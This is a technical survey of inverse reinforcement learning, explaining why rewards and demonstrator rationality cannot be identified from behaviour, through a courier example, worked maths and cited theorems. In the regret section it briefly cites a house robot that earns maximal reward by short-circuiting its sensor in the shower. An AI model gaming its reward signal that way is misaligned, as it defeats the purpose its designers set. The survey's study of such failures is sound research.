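# Non-identifiability of reward and rationality from unranked suboptimal demonstrations

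## What is inferred when a machine learns a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which gives each state, or each state and action, a number for how good it is, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. An IRL algorithm instead receives records of behaviour, such as someone driving a car or playing a video game, and looks for a reward function that would account for them. Each record is called a demonstration, and the person or agent whose behaviour it records is the demonstrator. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have long worked on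 a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice.

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Real demonstrators often do not, and their attempts may not be ranked from better to worse. It is unclear how much anyone can learn from such suboptimal, unranked demonstrations.

### States, actions and returns

Nearly all of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

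A policy π fixes which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Averaging over chance gives the expected return of a policy:

J(π | R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

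J ranks all policies from worst to best, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher J. The IRL problem is to infer R from the demonstrations and everything in the list except R.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a further assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. One common model has the demonstrator choose optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, has the demonstrator choose better options more often but not always. A third only limits how much the demonstrator loses through mistakes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that work based on these different models estimates different reward functions from the same observed policy. The true map from reward to policy,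 here called the planner, is in effect a second unknown in addition to the reward.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler alternative to learning a reward. It trains a model to copy what the demonstrator did in each recorded state, without inferring what the demonstrator wanted. This may be enough to reproduce familiar behaviour in familiar circumstances.

However, copying behaviour gives little guidance once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour is weak evidence of what buyers would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues used buyers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed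 the outcomes those preferences would produce under other rates. By their estimates, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

Rawat and Rust also describe an application of IRL to route choice that they believe is the largest published so far. Its designers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

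Another reason is that some rewards are hard to write by hand. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver balances many considerations but would struggle to state exactly how much weight to give each. Sometimes the reward itself is of interest, as when biologists use IRL to study what an animal is pursuing.

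The most relevant reason to infer a reward here is the hope of doing better than the demonstrator, since a perfect copy of a clumsy performance is still clumsy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) argues that a learner that could work out what a poor demonstrator was attempting should, in principle, be able to do it more skilfully. It also criticises existing IRL methods for not achieving this, because they looked for a reward under which the demonstrations already appear close to optimal. Doing better than the demonstrator therefore depends on separating what the demonstrator wanted from how well the demonstrator achieved it.

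### A courier with three routes

Suppose a courier travels from the same depot to the same customer each morning by one of three routes, A, B or C. All three are open every day, and nothing relevant to the choice changes between mornings. Over a long period, an observer sees the courier take A on 60 per cent of mornings, B on 40 per cent, and C never.

In this decision process, the courier chooses among three actions in a single state, and a delivery ends the episode. Discounting plays no part. The reward function consists of three numbers, r_A, r_B and r_C, and the courier's expected return is 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B.

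The observer cannot tell whether the courier is doing well or whether anyone could do better, because the observer does not know the three numbers and nobody has said which mornings went well. The observer also cannot tell from the record why C is missing. The courier may dislike C, may never have heard of it, or may avoid it out of habit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, makes the general point that we can infer payoffs from choices only if we make assumptions about which options people had and what they knew about them.

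### What data can and cannot fix

If the observer had watched for only ten mornings, the figure of 60 per cent would be unreliable. The usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way after 100 mornings and about one after 10,000. More watching reduces this uncertainty, but even an observer who knew the courier's policy exactly would still be uncertain about the reward and rationality behind it.

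A quantity is non-identifiable if two different values of it predict exactly the same data, so that no amount of data can determine which is correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, without further structure, the reward in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is non-identifiable whichever estimation method one uses, because more than one reward fits the same behaviour.

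The behaviour can still be useful evidence, because one may not need to know the reward itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a precise test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever one wants to compute from R. The data suffice for g exactly when any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. One can then compute g without knowing which of those rewards is correct.

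This suggests working with all the candidates at once. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the data and with the stated assumptions about the demonstrator. To define it for an imperfect demonstrator one needs a measure of imperfection, and the usual one is the optimality gap, the return of the best possible policy minus the demonstrator's return, both under the same reward:

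gap(R) = max over π of J(π | R) − J(π_D | R)

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy. For the courier this is the largest of r_A, r_B and r_C, minus 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B. The table works it out for four made-up rewards. The column for the best demonstration gives the return on the courier's best mornings.

| Reward for A, B, C | Courier's average return | Best demonstration | Best possible return | Optimality gap |
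|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 10, 5, 20 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set for a suboptimal demonstrator as all rewards under which the demonstrator's gap lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. When both bounds are zero, the demonstrator is optimal. If the observer somehow knows that the courier's gap is at most 2, only the first two rows of the table remain in the feasible set.

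The method takes the bound as an input, which is somewhat questionable because the bound already gives a good part of the answer to how well the courier is doing. The bound also has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the reward. A reward of (10, 0, 0) gives a gap of 4 and fails the test, while (2, 0, 0) gives a gap of 0.8 and passes, although both express the same preferences in different units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by considering only non-negative rewards that add up to one over all states and actions.

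### Three things one might want to recover

Papers in this field often use the phrase "recovering the reward" when a weaker result would be enough, which causes much confusion. Inference can have at least three targets, and evidence that is insufficient for one may be enough for another.

The strictest target of inference is the exact reward, which here means the numbers 10, 5 and 0. Hardly any use of IRL requires it, since doubling every number changes no decision.

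A less demanding target is the ordering of policies, meaning which of any two policies has the higher expected return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates Skalse and Abate's result that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds terms that depend on the states at the two ends of each step and cancel out along the way. The third shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. For the courier, these changes amount to rescaling the three numbers and adding a constant to each, so (10, 5, 0) and (110, 105, 100) order policies the same way.

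The ordering of policies contains more information than the ordering of routes. Rewards of (10, 5, 0) and (10, 9, 0) for routes A, B and C both put A above B and B above C, but they order policies differently. Under the first, a courier who always takes B has the same expected reward, 5, as one who tosses a coin between A and C. Under the second, the courier who always takes B gets 9, while the other still expects 5. Because policies can randomize between routes, their ordering determines the relative sizes of the differences in reward between routes.

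The inferred ordering also applies to only one environment. Suppose route A now crosses a bridge that is open nine mornings in ten, and the courier finds out only on arrival. One reward gives A 10 whatever happens, and another gives it 11 if the bridge is open and 1 if it is closed. Both average 10, so they rank every policy in this city the same way. If repairs then close the bridge on half of all mornings, A is still worth 10 under the first reward but only 6 under the second. If B is worth 8, A is the better route under the first reward and B under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. This somewhat weakens transfer to new situations as a reason for doing IRL.

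The weakest target is whether any policy is better than the demonstrator's, meaning whether the optimality gap is above zero. Anyone who knows the ordering of policies and the demonstrator's policy can work this out, but knowing that a better policy exists isn't enough to recover the ordering. For example, the courier could do better under both (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), by always taking A under the first and always taking B under the second. Someone who knew only that an improvement existed and guessed A would get a return of 5 under the second, less than the courier's 7.

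The right target depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy only requires a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They add that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies, since practical algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and the ranking of suboptimal policies then matters. Skalse and Abate stress that understanding a person's preferences requires more than producing an adequate imitation. A theorem about one target should therefore not be treated as a theorem about another. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier work on ranked demonstrations on these grounds, arguing that it guarantees improved performance but leaves open whether the right set of rewards has been recovered.

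### Better than the average, or better than the best?

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish two meanings of "better than the demonstrator". Under the true reward, a learned policy may have a higher expected return than the average of the demonstrations, or a higher expected return than the best of them.

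In Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, the Space Invaders demonstrations had an average score of 332.9 and a best score of 600. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an established imitation method used for comparison, scored 370.2, which beat the demonstrator's average but fell well short of the best demonstration. Comparing against the best demonstration can be unfair, because it is a single run and may owe something to luck. In a game with random elements, a mediocre player who plays a hundred times will have a top score well above their average without having become any better. The optimality gap compares expected returns, so it corresponds to the average score rather than the best.

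In the courier example, meeting each of the two standards depends on different facts about the routes. Someone can beat the courier's average by always taking the better of A and B, if they differ in value at all, or by taking C, if it is better than both. Only C, which the observer has never seen the courier take, could beat the best demonstration, because A and B both appear among the demonstrations.

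## How many rewards make the same behaviour optimal?

Even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities exactly, infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell work out exactly which ones for an environment with finitely many states. More rewards fit when the observer does not know how rational the demonstrator is.

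### Ng and Russell's condition

In the basic version of the problem, rewards belong to states, so R is a list with one number per state. In each state, label the demonstrator's action a₁, so that the policy is simply "always take a₁". For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row s gives the probabilities of reaching each state after taking a in state s. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

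(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state, where I is the identity matrix.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s if the demonstrator takes a₁ from then on. This is the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a₁V, which gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The inverse equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by a demonstrator who starts in s. V(s) is the sum over all s′ of these expected visits multiplied by the reward in s′.

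Suppose the demonstrator takes some other action a once in state s, then returns to a₁. This deviation earns R(s) plus γ times row s of P_aV, while sticking to a₁ earns R(s) plus γ times row s of P_a₁V. R(s) and γ cancel, so no such deviation does better in any state when P_a₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition. Checking single deviations is enough because a policy that no single deviation can improve in any state is optimal. In the condition, P_a₁ − P_a is the difference between the two actions' next-state probabilities, and the other two factors give V, the value of each state.

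The zero reward always satisfies the condition, since it makes the left-hand side zero. Any constant reward does too, because if every state has reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ) and it makes no difference where an action leads. Ng and Russell call this multiplicity of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. Observing more optimal behaviour cannot exclude the zero reward, although a strict ranking of demonstrations can.

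### Half of the plane

A small example shows how large the set of possible rewards is. The environment has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. From either state, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. The demonstrator always goes to state 2.

Starting in state 2, the demonstrator collects R₂ + R₂/2 + R₂/4 + … = 2R₂. Starting in state 1, the demonstrator collects R₁ once and then half of 2R₂, for a total of R₁ + R₂. In both states, going to state 2 is optimal if 2R₂ ≥ R₁ + R₂, which simplifies to R₂ ≥ R₁.

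If we plot R₁ against R₂, the rewards that fit the behaviour fill the half-plane where R₁ ≤ R₂. This includes (0, 1), (−3, −2) and (4, 100), but not (1, 0). It also includes the boundary, where R₁ = R₂. A reward on the boundary is consistent with the behaviour but gives an observer no basis for choosing between the two states.

The courier's choices, by contrast, vary. If the courier were perfectly rational, taking A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on 40 per cent would require r_A = r_B, with r_C no higher, because anyone who strictly preferred A would never take B. The rewards that meet this condition form a much smaller set than half the space, but an exact tie is suspect. Rawat and Rust point out that the best action is generically unique, so random behaviour cannot in general be optimal. Economists explain such variation by assuming that the decision maker sees something the observer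 does not, such as the morning's traffic. That assumption doesn't apply here because the courier's mornings are all alike, so the courier is either exactly indifferent between A and B or not perfectly rational.

A courier who took A every morning would be easier to reconcile with perfect rationality. We could then say only that r_A is at least as high as r_B and r_C. The rewards (10, 5, 0), (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9) would all fit.

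### Changes that leave every decision alone

Some of these differences, such as a change of scale, do not affect the order of policies. Nor does adding a constant c to every reward, which adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, provided the process goes on forever. (If the agent can end an episode early, a constant does matter, because a positive one makes it worth staying longer.)

Other additions can change which behaviour is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an undiscounted example in which a cyclist loses 1 per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 from every round trip and its optimal policy is never to reach the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose simulated cyclist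 was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The fix is to charge 3 for every step back as well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalise this idea. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole course of action, the additions come to

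[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

Potential shaping can change what a reader might infer about the demonstrator from a reward. In the two-state example with reward (0, 1), let each state's potential be its value under the demonstrator's policy, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2.

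| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The demonstrator likes being in state 2 under the original reward, but under the new one it gets nothing from state 2 and dislikes going to state 1. Both rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a similar example of an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

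Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping may make the wrong policy optimal. Within a single known environment, though, many other changes leave the optimal policies unchanged. For the courier who always takes A, the rewards (10, 5, 0) and (10, 9, 0) both make that route optimal, even though no scaling or shaping turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues' *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the 1999 result by describing every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

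### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell's own remedy is to pick the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. Among the rewards that satisfy their condition, with an upper limit on their size, they look for the one that maximizes

Σ_s min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

where P_a(s) is row s of P_a. The first sum is the margin, meaning how much better the demonstrator's action is than the next-best one, added up over states. The second is a penalty that favours small rewards and rewards that are zero in most states, and λ sets its weight. The upper limit is necessary because doubling R would otherwise double the whole score. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

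For the courier who always takes A, the margin is r_A minus the larger of r_B and r_C. With rewards limited to between −10 and 10, the best choice of (r_A, r_B, r_C) depends on λ. It is (10, −10, −10) when λ is below 0.5, (10, 0, 0) when λ is between 0.5 and 1, and (0, 0, 0) when λ is above 1. The last of these is the degenerate reward that the method was supposed to avoid.

In all three cases B and C get the same reward, but nothing in the courier's behaviour supports this. If the true reward is (10, 9, 0) and A closes for repairs, an observer who relied on (10, 0, 0) would have no reason to choose B over C, and might choose C, which is worth 0, instead of B, which is worth 9.

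A perfectly rational courier takes A every morning whether A is better by 10 or by 0.01, so the size of the margin cannot be inferred from the data. Favouring a large margin makes some sense for people who make mistakes. They are more likely to slip when the options are close, so a strong preference explains consistent behaviour better than a weak one. Ng and Russell describe their selection rules as heuristics. Shehab and colleagues list several others, including choosing a reward that depends only on states in the hope that it will transfer better, and report no consensus on which to use.

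### Watching the same demonstrator elsewhere

More evidence can rule out candidate rewards, which a selection rule cannot do. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two parts. Representational unidentifiability covers constant rewards, which make every behaviour optimal, and differences in scale or an added constant, which never affect a decision. Experimental unidentifiability covers rewards that express different preferences but make the same behaviour optimal in the observed environment.

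They remove differences of scale and level by rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. In the two-state example, every reward with R₂ above R₁ then becomes (0, 1). Half of the plane fits the behaviour, but apart from its boundary, that half contains only one preference. For the courier who always takes A and isn't indifferent among the routes, A becomes 1 and the worse of the other two becomes 0. Experimental unidentifiability remains, because we still don't know which of B and C is worse, or where the better one lies between 0 and 1.

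Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be somewhat rewarding too, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls separates the two explanations. If the agent then goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, y must be worth something, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

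An experimenter with complete control over the transition probabilities can eliminate experimental unidentifiability in two stages. In the first, the experimenter offers direct choices to find the best and worst options. In the courier example, if A closes and the courier takes B, then B is at least as good as C, so C's reward is set to 0.

In the second stage, the experimenter offers the courier a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If the true reward is (10, 9, 0), B is worth 0.9 on the new scale. A gamble with an even chance of A is worth 0.5, and the courier turns it down, so B is worth at least 0.5. The courier also turns down gambles with a 75 and an 87.5 per cent chance of A, but accepts one with a 93.75 per cent chance. After these four gambles, the observer knows that B lies between 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further gamble halves the range.

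The experimenter can run these searches for many states at once in the same environment. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). With 1,024 states and an error of about a thousandth, it takes roughly ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to place all the others.

A demonstrator with a constant reward is indifferent to everything and may behave in any way. No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant.

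Amin and Singh also consider it unrealistic to expect complete control over an agent's environment, so they study experimenters who can only choose from a limited set of environments. In their test, the experimenter could build walls in a maze of 100 squares, of which one had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 1,300 variants of an approach that used a single maze and Ng and Russell's selection rule. Even the best variant's error on its worst square averaged more than 5. Their own method repeatedly chooses the maze that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards. They prove that this greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan. In later work, Amin, Jiang and Singh have a learner act for a person in a series of tasks and receive a demonstration whenever its behaviour falls short of what the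 person would have done. The learner aims to keep the number of these shortfalls low.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator understands each new environment and behaves optimally in it immediately, which would be hard for a courier on unfamiliar roads. The second is that rewards depend only on states. If they can also depend on moves between states, no experiment that keeps the discount factor fixed can rule out potential shaping, because the cancellation in its proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The observer still couldn't tell a liking for state 2 from a dislike of going to state 1.

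### Assuming more about the reward

An observer who cannot change the environment can instead restrict what the reward may look like. Shehab and colleagues do this for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because it can arise afresh at every step. They use a slightly softened form of optimality, in which the demonstrator maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the demonstrator spreads choices over the available actions. Every action then has some chance of being taken, and the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

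r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

where ν can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. The last two terms are potential shaping with potential −ν. In this model, a fully known policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping and no further.

To choose among these rewards, Shehab and colleagues look for one that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each period of constant reward as far as the policy allows before starting a new one. They prove that it runs in polynomial time and finds a reward with the fewest changes. A second method looks for rewards built from the fewest features.

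If a demonstrator's goals rarely change, the first method can rule out many spurious explanations. It still doesn't make the answer unique, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the policy and the number of changes the same. If the goals change often, the algorithm may return a reward that changes less often but still fits the policy perfectly, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

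### Keeping the whole set

The remaining option is to estimate the whole feasible reward set and put off choosing a reward from it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes this as its main goal and measures success by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. This distance is small only if every reward in either set has a close neighbour in the other. A learner that has a fixed batch of data and cannot explore may be unable to recover even the set. Lazzati and colleagues describe earlier work on this case, which found that the learner can at best estimate a subset and a superset of the feasible set.

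Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask how to act in a new environment without further data or any known structure in the reward. They sort existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any feasible reward and act on it. "Worst-case" methods minimize the largest loss under any feasible reward. "On-average" methods minimize a weighted average of the loss over the feasible set.

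The courier in the earlier example always takes A, and rewards are limited to between 0 and 10. If A closes, a best-case method may choose B or C, depending on which reward it happened to pick. Always choosing B could lose as much as 10, as could always choosing C, but tossing a coin has an expected loss of at most 5, so a worst-case method tosses a coin. If all feasible rewards get equal weight, the average reward is 7.5 for A and 3.75 for each of B and C, so an on-average method rates B and C equally.

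Lazzati and Metelli favour the on-average approach, which is also convenient. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid. Suppose the courier can now choose between B and a road that leads to A or C with equal probability. Under the centroid, the road is worth 5.625 and B is worth 3.75, so the best choice is the road. If the true reward is (10, 9, 0), this choice is a mistake, because the road is worth 5 and B is worth 9.

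The answer also depends on how the rewards are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits favours some policies over others. The two-state example is an extreme case, with four deterministic policies: always going to 1, always going to 2, always staying put and always switching. Each of the first two is optimal for half of all rewards, while the last two are optimal only when R₁ and R₂ are exactly equal. Someone who spread belief evenly over rewards would therefore expect almost never to see staying put or switching. When rewards depend on actions as well as states, every deterministic policy gets some weight, though the weights are generally still unequal.

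Lazzati and Metelli therefore reshape the set of allowed rewards so that every policy the demonstrator might show is equally likely in advance. They derive a formula for the resulting centroid and give an efficient algorithm for estimating it from demonstrations. This removes the bias among policies, but whether all policies should be equally likely is debatable. Few real couriers switch routes every morning for the sake of it, so giving that habit the same prior probability as always taking the fastest road is a substantive assumption.

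## Why can behaviour alone not separate a reward from the planner that pursues it?

Ng and Russell's condition narrows down the reward only because it assumes the demonstrator chooses optimally. An observer who doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is must infer both the reward and the planner from a single policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) find that the policy does not rule out any reward without some assumption about the planner.

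### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann start with a known environment and a set of candidate rewards. Each candidate R assigns every state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so p(R) is what a demonstrator with planner p would do if its reward were R. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's skill, bias, habit and confusion. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy for any reward. A short-sighted planner returns a policy that takes only the next step into account. A very lazy planner returns the same policy whatever the reward is, such as always taking the open road whose name comes first alphabetically.

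A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π. The observer wants to know which compatible pair is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, to separate this question from any shortage of data. More observation would not help, because the observer can already predict every action.

Their policies are deterministic, so in this example the courier uses route A every morning. (The argument also works if the courier divides mornings between A and B.) One compatible pair combines perfect rationality with rewards of (1, 0.5, 0) for A, B and C, which makes A the best route. Another combines the alphabetical planner with rewards of (−1, 0, 1), so the courier takes the worst of the three routes every day.

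### Any reward fits any behaviour

The first part of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward, including R.

Second, any planner that returns π for at least one reward is, by definition, compatible with π under that reward. An observer who sees the courier take A can discard a planner that always takes B, but cannot rule out any reward.

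Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The theorem still matters because it defeats a natural plan, which is to let a flexible learning algorithm estimate the demonstrator's goals and biases together and rely on a large amount of data to sort them out. In probabilistic terms, the algorithm needs to know how likely the observed policy is under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

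Here P(p) is the probability that the demonstrator has planner p, before anyone looks at the behaviour. The left-hand side is undefined until someone specifies P(p).

Suppose, for example, that the courier's reward is either (1, 0, −1) or (−1, 0, 1), with equal probability, and that the courier either always picks the best route or always picks the worst. The courier takes A. This fits the first reward if the courier picks the best route and the second if the courier picks the worst. An observer who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the courier picks the best route should now be 90 per cent sure of the first reward, and one who was 50 per cent sure should be 50 per cent sure. Watching for ten thousand more mornings would not change either figure, because the courier takes A every morning under both explanations.

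### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that are easy to build from any policy, and call them degenerate. For the courier who always takes A, they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward for A, B, C | Courier's optimality gap | What a machine maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "take A" for any reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Anything |
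| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Take A |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, 0 | 1 | Take B or C |

The indifferent planner comes from the proof of the theorem. It is paired with the zero reward, which is a problem even when the demonstrator is rational, because every behaviour is optimal under it. The zero reward also gives a machine no basis for choosing between actions.

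The reward in the second pair gives 1 to the action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 to every other action. A machine that maximizes it copies the demonstrator exactly, mistakes included, as behavioural cloning would without inferring a reward. For the courier, this reward expresses the same preferences as (10, 0, 0), one of the answers that Ng and Russell's selection rule produced.

The third pair is the dangerous one because its reward penalizes whatever the demonstrator does. If the courier stops at red lights, a machine acting on that reward would do anything except stop.

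The third pair comes from the second by a general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy, then so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R). So even if an observer finds the true explanation of the courier's behaviour, another explanation with all the preferences reversed fits the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simplest pair does not solve this problem.

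### At least half of the worst possible regret

A machine that must act without knowing the reward might settle for limiting the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann examine how far it can do so using a result about faulty reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the high one in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. A machine that learns from a demonstrator with an unknown planner faces much the same problem, with behaviour in place of the sensor reading.

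Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward. Applied to planners, their bound means that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which that policy has at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 and pair R with 1 − R, but for rewards between −1 and 1, R can be paired with −R instead. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected returns any policy can get under R, and let J be the expected return of the machine's policy under R.

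- Under R, the machine's regret is M − J.
- Under −R, the best possible return is −m and the machine gets −J, so its regret is J − m.

The regrets under R and −R add up to M − m, whatever J is, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. If we choose R to make M − m as large as possible, then M − m is the largest regret that any policy can have. By the first theorem, watching the demonstrator rules out neither R nor −R, so the machine risks at least half of that maximum regret.

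On the courier's three routes, the largest possible regret is 2, which happens when someone takes a route worth −1 while another is worth 1. The bound therefore implies that the machine's worst-case regret is at least 1. A machine that copies the courier and always takes A has a regret of 2 if the reward is (−1, 1, 0). Tossing a coin between A and B has the same worst-case regret, since the reward could be (−1, −1, 1). The safest policy is to choose each route with probability one third. Its worst case is a reward such as (1, −1, −1), which gives an expected reward of −1/3 and a regret of 4/3. No policy can do better, because at least one route must have a probability of one third or less, and that route could be the only good one. With just two routes, choosing by a fair coin gives a worst-case regret of exactly 1, so the bound's factor of one half cannot be improved in general.

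*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem about proportions. In its simplest example, only one of two states carries a reward, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state carries the reward.

The safest policy for the three routes makes no use of the courier's behaviour, so a machine that had never seen the courier could follow it with the same guarantee. This is a worst-case result and doesn't account for how probable the bad rewards are. Someone confident that couriers mostly take good roads should expect to lose little by copying one. That confidence is a belief about the planner, and the bound applies only to machines without such a belief.

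### Why more environments do not help

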